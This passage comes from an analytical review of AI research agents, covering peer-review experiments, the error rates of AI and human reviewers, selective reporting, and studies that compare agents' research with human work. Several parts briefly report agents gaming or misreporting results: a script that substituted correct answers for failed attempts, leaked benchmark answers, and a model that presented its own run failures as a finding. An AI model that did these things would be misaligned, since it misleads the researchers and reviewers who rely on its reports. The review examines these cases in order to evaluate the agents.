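- In 53% of the records, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested.
- In 68%, it obtained a result and carried on without using it.
- In 71%, it never revised a belief.
- In 26%, it revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it.
- In 7%, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

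These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a revision was needed, since an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Agents also ignored results more often in the procedural tasks (82%) than in those that depended on testing hypotheses (60%), where ignoring them probably does more harm. The three models studied were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude also labeled the records, though its labels agreed with those of human experts about 96% of the time on a set of 25 records. All three models are well behind the current leaders, so the study describes how older models behaved.

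Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model cannot fix these habits. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the choice between two ways of connecting it to its tools. But both were simple designs, and neither required the agent to keep track of its hypotheses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested software that does. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With the new software, the agent recorded each hypothesis, its test, the evidence and the resulting change in belief. It also checked its final rules by predicting the structures of materials it had not yet examined. Software can therefore produce the missing behavior, although a written update may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

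The method matters as well as the result, because readers can check a result on its own only when they have all the evidence. If an agent ignores a contradictory measurement, that measurement may never reach the paper. An agent can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites physics simulations in which agents found the correct answer but defended a wrong mechanism. A paper from such a run could report reproducible numbers but explain them incorrectly.

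### The case for consistency

Consistency is still valuable, because much human research lacks it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies with runnable code reproduced fully. Huang had an agent repeat the calculations in 111 published physics papers. The agent raised substantive concerns about the methods of around 42% of them, and nearly all of these concerns emerged only when it ran the calculations. The concerns are not confirmed errors, but they suggest that a reader can miss a lot without the files.

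Consistency matters mainly because it lets readers find a study's other faults. In the 40-abstract example, a reader with the code could test the winning rule on new papers and find in an afternoon that it doesn't work. If the reported 75% had come from a different program, or from no program at all, nobody could tell what had gone wrong. A pipeline can also save every failed run and abandoned plan, which few human laboratories do. A consistent but invalid study can therefore be more useful than an inconsistent one that happens to reach the right answer, because other researchers can see what to change.

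Agents can do some of this checking themselves. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents that help produce a claim from existing data should mainly look for ways it could fail. Otherwise they can quickly generate many plausible analyses and keep the most favorable. For the 40 abstracts, an agent could shuffle the labels at random and repeat the search. If the best rule still scored around 75%, the original result would not be evidence of a real pattern.

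All these checks require access to more than the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated submission. They note that referees currently judge mainly the finished paper and only occasionally look at the code.

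## What acceptance by reviewers shows

Approval by referees is the best-known evidence that a pipeline can do research, although referees rarely look at the code. The usual example is The AI Scientist's workshop paper, and a paper by another system has passed review at a more selective conference. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same referees accept weak papers and how many other papers the developers tried.

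### The workshop experiment

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, was part of ICLR 2025. Sakana AI and its partners had permission from the conference's leaders, the workshop's organizers and a university ethics board. Their three papers were among the 43 under review. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any accepted paper because the field had no settled rules for publishing AI-generated papers.

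Before submission, people filtered the output in three steps. They chose ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could carry out. They dropped runs whose code failed or did not test the stated hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and excess length. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues list how many candidates people chose from at each step to get each submitted paper:

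| Paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional generalization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise | 25 (same pool) | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

These counts imply heavier selection than the "roughly twenty" ideas per batch in *The AI Scientist-v2*, the team's earlier account.

The successful paper was the study of arithmetic expressions. Its referees gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. But Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organizers never held the final review, at which they could have rejected it.

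The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, which limits what an acceptance can show. If 10% of submissions are important and the referees accept all of them, important papers still make up only 10/70, or 14%, of those accepted. For a typical submission, acceptance can multiply the probability of any good quality by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, at the workshop and 1/0.32, or about 3.1, at the main conference.

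One acceptance in three is below the workshop's average, but three papers are too few to draw a conclusion from. If each paper had had a 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop would still have accepted one or none of them about 22% of the time.

The team also reviewed the papers itself, with access to the code, and found problems in the successful one that the referees could not have seen. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. A network could answer those from memory, so any improvement in generalization would show up mainly in the other 43%. The overlap is a serious weakness because the paper's main finding is that a method brought no improvement.

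Other problems were visible in the text. The paper credited a standard type of network, the LSTM, to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 article that introduced it. It also described the penalty unclearly. The penalty applied to the representation of each input symbol, but readers might think it applied to the network's hidden state, which is its running memory of the sequence. The referee who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake, and so recommended a slightly different experiment from the one the system had run. Another referee, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

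The team judged this paper a borderline accept for the workshop and none of the three good enough for the main conference.

The choice of a workshop that publishes negative results also helped with acceptance. A pipeline whose ideas often fail produces many such results, and most venues would be less interested in them. Sakana AI defends the choice by saying that science needs more places to publish negative results, which is a good reason to hold such a workshop.

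### Zochi and Agents4Science

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper on the safety of language models accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, the leading meeting in language processing. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20% (ACL, 2025). Acceptance there can therefore be much stronger evidence than acceptance at the workshop, since the limit on its strength is about 5, compared with 1.4 for the workshop.

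Accounts of what people contributed differ. Joanne, relaying the company's claims in the forum post *First AI Author at ACL 2025 Main Conference*, writes that people formatted the paper, polished the figures, checked the results and wrote the reply to the referees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, likewise list manuscript preparation, internal review and the reply as human work. Lu and colleagues, whose system is a rival, add that people steered Zochi's experiments in a similar trial of AI-written papers. Because people could answer the referees' objections in the reply before the decision, the acceptance reflects some human argument as well as the system's research. Joanne doesn't mention how many other papers the company submitted.

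Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and people to disclose their contributions. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models scored the complete submissions, a human expert read each of the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organizers accepted 48.

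Authors estimated the human share of the work at four stages: hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. People contributed more to the first two, which largely determine a study's originality. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. They may be right, but the difference amounts to about four accepted papers and rests on the authors' own estimates. AI did most of the work at every stage in nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

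Experts who read the papers had mixed opinions. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler told Science News (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, 2025) that those she reviewed were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". However, the idea for one of the three top papers, a simulated job market, came from ChatGPT. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the hiring platform Upwork, described the kinds of problems her company deals with, asked the model for suggestions, and recognized which one was worth pursuing.

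### Two committees, same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees to measure how much the conference's decisions depend on who reviews a paper.

In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Each accepted only about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who ran that experiment, later analyzed the referees' scores as a sum of three parts:

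score = shared view of the paper + referee's general leniency + referee's own view of the paper

After differences in leniency were removed, the referees' shared view accounted for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation. The other half came from referees' individual opinions.

The 2021 experiment was larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35%. Leaving out 118 papers that their authors withdrew, the decisions were:

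| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee A accepted** | 99 | 107 |
| **Committee A rejected** | 96 | 462 |

Committee B accepted 48% of the papers that committee A accepted (99 of 206) and 17% of the papers that committee A rejected (96 of 558). The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is therefore about 2.8. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers. If decisions on a paper are counted as consistent whenever a committee said that its decision could have gone the other way, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%. But in 24 cases, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

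Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. One committee chose 29 papers for the most prestigious presentations and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

Agreement between the committees would not prove that they were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both select papers by counting references. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also checked the 2014 decisions against citations seven years later. Referees' scores had essentially no correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05), but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the referees were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Part of the difference could be statistical, since accepted papers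 all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations.

### The Automated Reviewer's error rates

Human review is slow, so developers often use AI reviewers to score their papers. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives a manuscript's text and the NeurIPS guidelines but does not search the literature or see the experiment logs. If a paper presents an old method under a new name, the reviewer can recognize the method only from its training.

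Lu and colleagues compared the reviewing model's decisions with those of ICLR. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it accepted 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance by the model is therefore 83/52, or about 1.6.

Suppose a paper starts with a 32% chance of acceptance, the rate at the main conference. Its odds are 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. An acceptance by the Automated Reviewer multiplies those odds by 1.6 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The table makes the same calculation for a human committee, using the NeurIPS figures, and for rejections.

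| | Automated Reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers it accepts | 83% | 48% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 52% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Probability after an acceptance | 43% | 57% |
| Probability after a rejection | 14% | 23% |

Sakana AI announced in 2026 that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". This is true of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The Automated Reviewer and the human committee both score about 66%. But the Automated Reviewer accepts too many papers, while the human committee rejects many that a second committee accepted. The Automated Reviewer's rejections are therefore more informative than a human committee's. Its acceptances are less informative, yet developers usually report acceptances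 and high scores.

The comparison is approximate because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the human figures come from a different conference and year. The AI reviewer's leniency also depends on its instructions. In a smaller test of single reviews, Lu and colleagues told the model to reject a paper when uncertain, and it accepted 59% of the papers that humans had accepted and 18% of those they had rejected, a ratio of about 3.3. When told to accept if uncertain, it accepted all of the first group and 88% of the second, a ratio of 1.1. These rates have margins of error of up to about 10 percentage points, but they suggest that a stricter AI reviewer could be about as informative as a human committee.

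Scores also depend on which model reviews the paper. At Agents4Science, the three AI reviewers had the same instructions and a scale from 1 to 6, but GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 2.73 points and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human referee suspected that the authors had shown only their favorable results. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

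All these rates measure how well one reviewer predicts a conference's decision, not whether a paper is true or original. Conference decisions are noisy, so even a perfect judge of quality would often disagree with them. The ratios of 1.6 and 2.8 may therefore understate how well reviewers detect the qualities that committees agree on. Correcting for this noise still wouldn't make the ratios a measure of truth or originality. For example, the workshop's referees passed the paper with overlapping data, so a reviewer that matched their decisions perfectly would have passed it too.

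The error rates also come from papers written mostly by people. A pipeline can produce fluent text, tidy figures and a complete set of experiments for an idea that a human researcher would have dropped, so reviewers may wrongly accept its papers more often. Wechsler warned that AI's technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment".

AI reviewers are nevertheless becoming a standard measure. Pfister (2026) reports in *ScientistTwo* that the Google pipeline's papers get higher average ratings from AI reviewers than human-written papers from leading conferences. The pipeline also puts its work through simulated peer review, so some of the advantage may come from fitting the papers to such reviewers. Zhang and colleagues, who used an AI reviewer from Stanford, caution against relying on its scores alone.

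### Unreported submissions

Announcing only acceptances weakens the evidence in the same way as showing only the best of many runs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and never mention the rejections.

Suppose that a developer submits ten weak papers, and that each has a 17% chance of wrongful acceptance, as in the NeurIPS data. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is:

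1 − (1 − 0.17)^10 ≈ 0.84

Ten strong papers, each with a 48% chance, would almost certainly produce at least one acceptance, and ten weak papers would do so with a probability of about 0.84. If the developer announces only that a paper got in, the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.84, or 1.2, instead of 2.8. If readers knew all ten results, exactly one acceptance would instead be strong evidence that the papers are weak, because that outcome has a probability of about 32% if they are weak and 1.3% if they are strong.

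The AI Scientist's developers avoided this problem by reporting all three results and submitting to no other venue. However, they had made a selection earlier, when they chose one of 24 write-ups for the successful paper. Picking the most coherent and best-formatted draft improves a paper's chances with referees even if all the drafts describe the same idea equally well.

Human researchers also resubmit rejected papers, and few list the rejections when a paper is finally accepted. The difference is scale, since a pipeline may need only hours to produce another paper and a research group may need months.

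### Is blind review a fair test?

Lu and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system and compare it to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Human researchers face the same referees and luck, and universities treat their acceptances as achievements. Referees who don't know which papers come from a machine can't hold those papers to a different standard. Counting an acceptance in a person's favor but dismissing the same acceptance for a machine would be inconsistent.

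The argument makes a persuasive case that a machine's paper should get the same credit for an acceptance as a human's paper, as long as referees are equally good at spotting weak papers of both kinds. But an acceptance may not deserve much credit in either case. Cortes and Lawrence drew the same lesson about human researchers, and recommended that the field put less weight on publications at top conferences when it judges individuals.

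Acceptance is also rarely the only evidence about a human researcher. Colleagues can ask how the idea arose, why the researcher chose one experiment over another and what went wrong along the way, and they can watch what the researcher does next. Conference referees may have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. To get closer scrutiny, Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers to grade an agent's attempt at a question the graders had already studied, though the graders knew the work came from an AI.

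Blind review would be more informative with a larger, random sample. If a developer submitted 100 papers chosen at random from a pipeline's output and reported every decision, chance would affect the result much less. An acceptance rate of 32% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough for a rough comparison with human submissions. But this would give referees a lot of extra work, and Sakana AI limited its experiment to three papers to avoid overburdening them. A larger sample also can't correct for faults that referees consistently miss, such as overlapping data in code they never open.

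## Agents' research compared with people's research

Several studies from the second half of 2026 compare agents' research with people's more directly than conference decisions do, since a decision shows only whether a paper met the standard for acceptance. Some compare agents' papers with human papers on the same subject. In others, agents work on a question that people have already worked on.

### A society of 936 agents

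The largest is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors posted in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and shared them on a common server. People chose the topics and supplied computers and money, but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, so that others could check the results by running the code. The whole archive is public, including the reviews and chat logs, as Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track.

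The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human-written preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models read the full texts without author information and rated them on a 10-point scale.

| Quality | Agents' average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
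| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage may therefore be due to that pipeline rather than to agents in general.

The judges are another weakness because they read only text. In a separate test within the study, all 21 text-only AI judges failed a simple check against text with its words scrambled. Judges like these may give high marks to wording that merely sounds careful. Of 552 agent abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated that result as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic calibration error, because an experiment that is too small can easily miss a real effect. People make the same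 mistake, so the 68% doesn't contradict the ratings, but it makes a two-point lead in calibration harder to trust.

### Audits with and without the code

The study also tested how well agents check one another's work. In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editor and referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or less than four cents each.

The journal's referees saw only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one. The sample is small, but Luo and colleagues found almost the same ratio for a model that judged papers without their logs and code.

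Access to the code made a large difference to the review process. When a credit outage stopped the referees' work, the agent editor read the code behind three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them. In one case, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

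A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs that ran on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' labels were therefore informative, but nobody could tell which major criticisms were right without running the programs.

In another set of audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Those audits checked whether the numbers matched their files, while the guest editor's programs checked whether the conclusion followed from the data, so the two sets of results are compatible. The agents kept excellent records, including a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, but still drew many wrong conclusions from them. At one point, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors,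 which occur when a program sends too many requests to a model, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Few new methods in continual learning

The AI judges saw only a small gap in novelty, but the researchers found a much larger one in a second comparison. It covered the agents' largest line of research, continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new tasks without losing earlier skills. The researchers compared the 125 core studies in this line with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026.

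| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method tested | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in an experimental setup they had built themselves and stopped there. Even when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

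The comparison favors people because it includes every core agent study but only the human papers that passed review, so the real gap is likely to be smaller than 20% against 90%. If conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and no rejected paper introduced anything new, 22.5% of all human submissions (0.25 × 90%) would introduce something new, about the same share as for the agents. But many rejected papers also propose new methods, so a real gap probably remains.

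Conferences tend to reward new methods, whereas the agents' community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Equal credit is good for honest reporting, but it gives agents less reason to keep working until they have a solution.

Press coverage emphasized the lack of new concepts. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reported that the agents still need human guidance. "Less novel" fairly describes the continual-learning studies, but the preprint ratings alone would only weakly support the headline.

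The agents also built little on one another's work. Their citation chains were no deeper than those in a random baseline. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leading approach instead of exploring others.

### Scientists grade an agent's answer to their own question

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a comparison based on far fewer papers but much closer reading. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

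The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables receives data unlike the data it was set up for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. The graders used a conference review form.

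| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Both papers' overall scores are clear rejections. Originality was neither paper's lowest score, although in Kirgis and colleagues' summary, neither grader found a novel contribution. The graders objected strongly to the experiments and reasoning. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, pointed out that the agent tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed.

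Both graders were impressed by the literature review and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics processors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but the agents solved almost every technical problem without help. However, little of the agents' reading appeared in their finished papers. They cited 16 and 36 works, which they discussed only superficially, while the human papers cited 52 and 69.

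Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures in the logs:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs, and rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats or made their claims narrower.
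- They did not start over when an approach failed. In the tables project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
- They managed their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

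In a progress report, Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. But Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results in a final paper to support a more attractive conclusion.

To check whether the model or the software had caused the first run's problems, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running agents. The new agent improved on the first run's mostly synthetic data by finding a real dataset. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it again made no novel contribution.

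The scores cover only two papers and are a limited basis for comparing agents with people. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so the scores compare the agents with a conference's standard rather than with a person on the same deadline. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Bias alone probably does not explain the rejections, though, because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either.

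The models are no longer current. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-up runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but do not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

The best evidence on newer models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October, when Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the output against the standards it sets for employees, and a score of 100% meant that a model could take over the task.

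Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that could be run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The agents that plotted rate-limit errors as a collapse had made the same kind of mistake.

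In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to correct these faults alone.

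The averages include graphics and other work besides research, so they don't measure research ability directly. Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do, which will always make models look worse than they would if tested on everything the staff do. For example, it dropped a simple charting task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

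A separate Epoch test looked only at invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars of computing, the agents' best attempt achieved only 15% of that technique's improvement. The test had a single target, which Epoch chose from techniques already known to work. Most human projects would probably fall short of it too, but people did find it, and the agents found nothing close to as good.

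### Rediscovering withheld findings

Agents get much closer to human results in a system designed to keep them working on hard questions. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested one such system, Station, on the questions of three papers that ICLR had selected for talks. The agents received each paper's main question and materials for studying it, such as a trained network, but they were not given the paper's findings and could not use the web. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. An AI judge then counted how many of these parts appeared in the agents' reports with supporting evidence, and a blinded expert largely agreed with the judge's verdicts.

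Station runs six agents at a time, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent chooses its own direction, and they read and build on one another's papers. To stop agents from giving up early, Du and Chung added a supervisor agent that holds the others to their research proposals for a fixed period, and a regular pause in which each agent must consider whether a human researcher would find its direction important.

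The table shows the share of findings recovered by Station, by a multi-agent version of Codex, and by the second version of The AI Scientist with three different models.

| Subject of the paper | Station | Codex | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a network plans in a box-pushing game | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
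| How recurrent networks remember and forget | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's agents mostly missed findings that depended on earlier ones. In the box-pushing game, they usually found the network's representation of its plans but were less successful at altering it to change those plans. They also did not discover that the network plans both forwards and backwards. In the study of memory, they put much of their effort into making networks remember more, which has a clear score, and neglected how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this a streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good rather than where the answer is likely to be.

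Without the two added features, Station's recovery on the box-pushing task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The reduced version still did far better than the other systems, which had the same total time for experiments, so much of Station's advantage must have come from something else. One possibility is the mix of models working in parallel, although Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which teams of agents did worse than their best member.

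The models may have read the three papers in training, which blocking the web doesn't prevent, and Station did best on the oldest paper, from ICLR 2025. But the other systems used the same or closely related models and recovered at most 19% of that paper's findings, so memory is unlikely to explain most of Station's result. Chung is also an author of that paper and knew its findings while helping to design the test.

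A rediscovery score does not count good findings that the human authors missed. To look for such findings, Du and Chung asked one of the box-pushing paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of these proposals a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and authors may undervalue directions they did not take.

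Station also produced some findings that appear to be new. In one open-ended task, agents studied how a language model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another model through training on unrelated number sequences. The transfer was strongest when the trained part of the second model was neither very small nor very large. Another team reported the same pattern in a paper published after the agents' training data ended. The agents then found that they could restore a failed transfer by training only the model's early layers, which Du and Chung believe nobody had reported before. They confirmed that the method worked for other traits. However, people picked this result out of the agents' output, as they had with The AI Scientist's workshop papers.

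### A theory-building task where AI did well

All the comparisons so far used human work that was already finished or a standard based on people's best work. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) instead gave people and language models the same new task. The participants were 25 models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral scholars. Seventeen of the people had published on racial or gender inequality.

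The task was to predict which features of an academic paper, alone or in pairs, go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title and abstract, and to propose a theory that explains why. The researchers compared the predictions with patterns that a machine-learning program had found in a large set of papers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is what random predictions would get, and −1 means that every prediction was in the wrong direction. Each group score combines the predictions of all the models or all the people.

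| | Average AI model | Average person | AI group | Human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |

Individually, the models matched or beat the people on each of these tasks. On pairs of features for gender, both did about as well as chance. The models' largest advantage was on pairs for race, where participants had to consider 78 possible combinations.

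Groups of people gained more than groups of AI agents from combining their predictions. On single features for race, the human score rose by 0.17 and the AI score by 0.06. The human predictions were more diverse, and combining predictions helps most when their errors differ and partly cancel out. The human groups' advantage on single features remained when the researchers compared groups of equal size. The human lead on single features for race was statistically significant, but the other two differences between the groups in the table were not.

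Independent raters who didn't know where the theories came from rated the AI theories higher than people's. The AI theories had more causal steps and more hidden variables, but this extra complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions. Li and colleagues call the complexity partly "ornamental", and found that people's theories predicted more accurately than AI theories of similar complexity. Raters can therefore reward a theory for detail that doesn't improve its predictions.

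The models were also more likely than the people to revise their theories to fit the results. The older agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied, by contrast, often ignored their own results. This may be because Li and colleagues showed participants the evidence and asked for a revised theory, while an agent in the middle of a project has to notice for itself that a result matters. Revising readily isn't always good, because a theorist who changes a theory to fit every new pattern will also fit some that are due to chance.

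The results may not carry over to other subjects, because the data were academic papers and language models are trained on many of them. People also chose the question and the features, so the task did not test whether a model could find a problem worth explaining.

### Which differences recur

The most consistent difference is that agents make a good start but don't develop it. Agents in the society of 936 diagnosed problems without solving them, and the agents in the shadow evaluations retreated to narrower hypotheses. Models at Epoch suggested good directions but weak experiments, and Station's agents missed findings that built on earlier ones. The graders included original authors, Epoch's staff and AI judges, so no single grader's bias can explain the pattern. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite older comparisons, from 2024 and 2025, that fit the pattern, in which agents beat human experts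 at AI research tasks when time was short and lost when they had longer.

Groups of agents also tend to explore less widely than groups of people. The theory-building study found this in predictions, and the survey of 6,749 scientists found that many models propose similar hypotheses. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study of research agents with the same result. The crowding around an early leader in the society of 936 may have a similar cause. Mixing models from several companies, as Station does, could reduce the problem, but nobody has tested the effect of mixing separately.

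Only two studies support a third finding. AI systems mistook a technical fault for a discovery in both the society of 936 and Epoch's first round.

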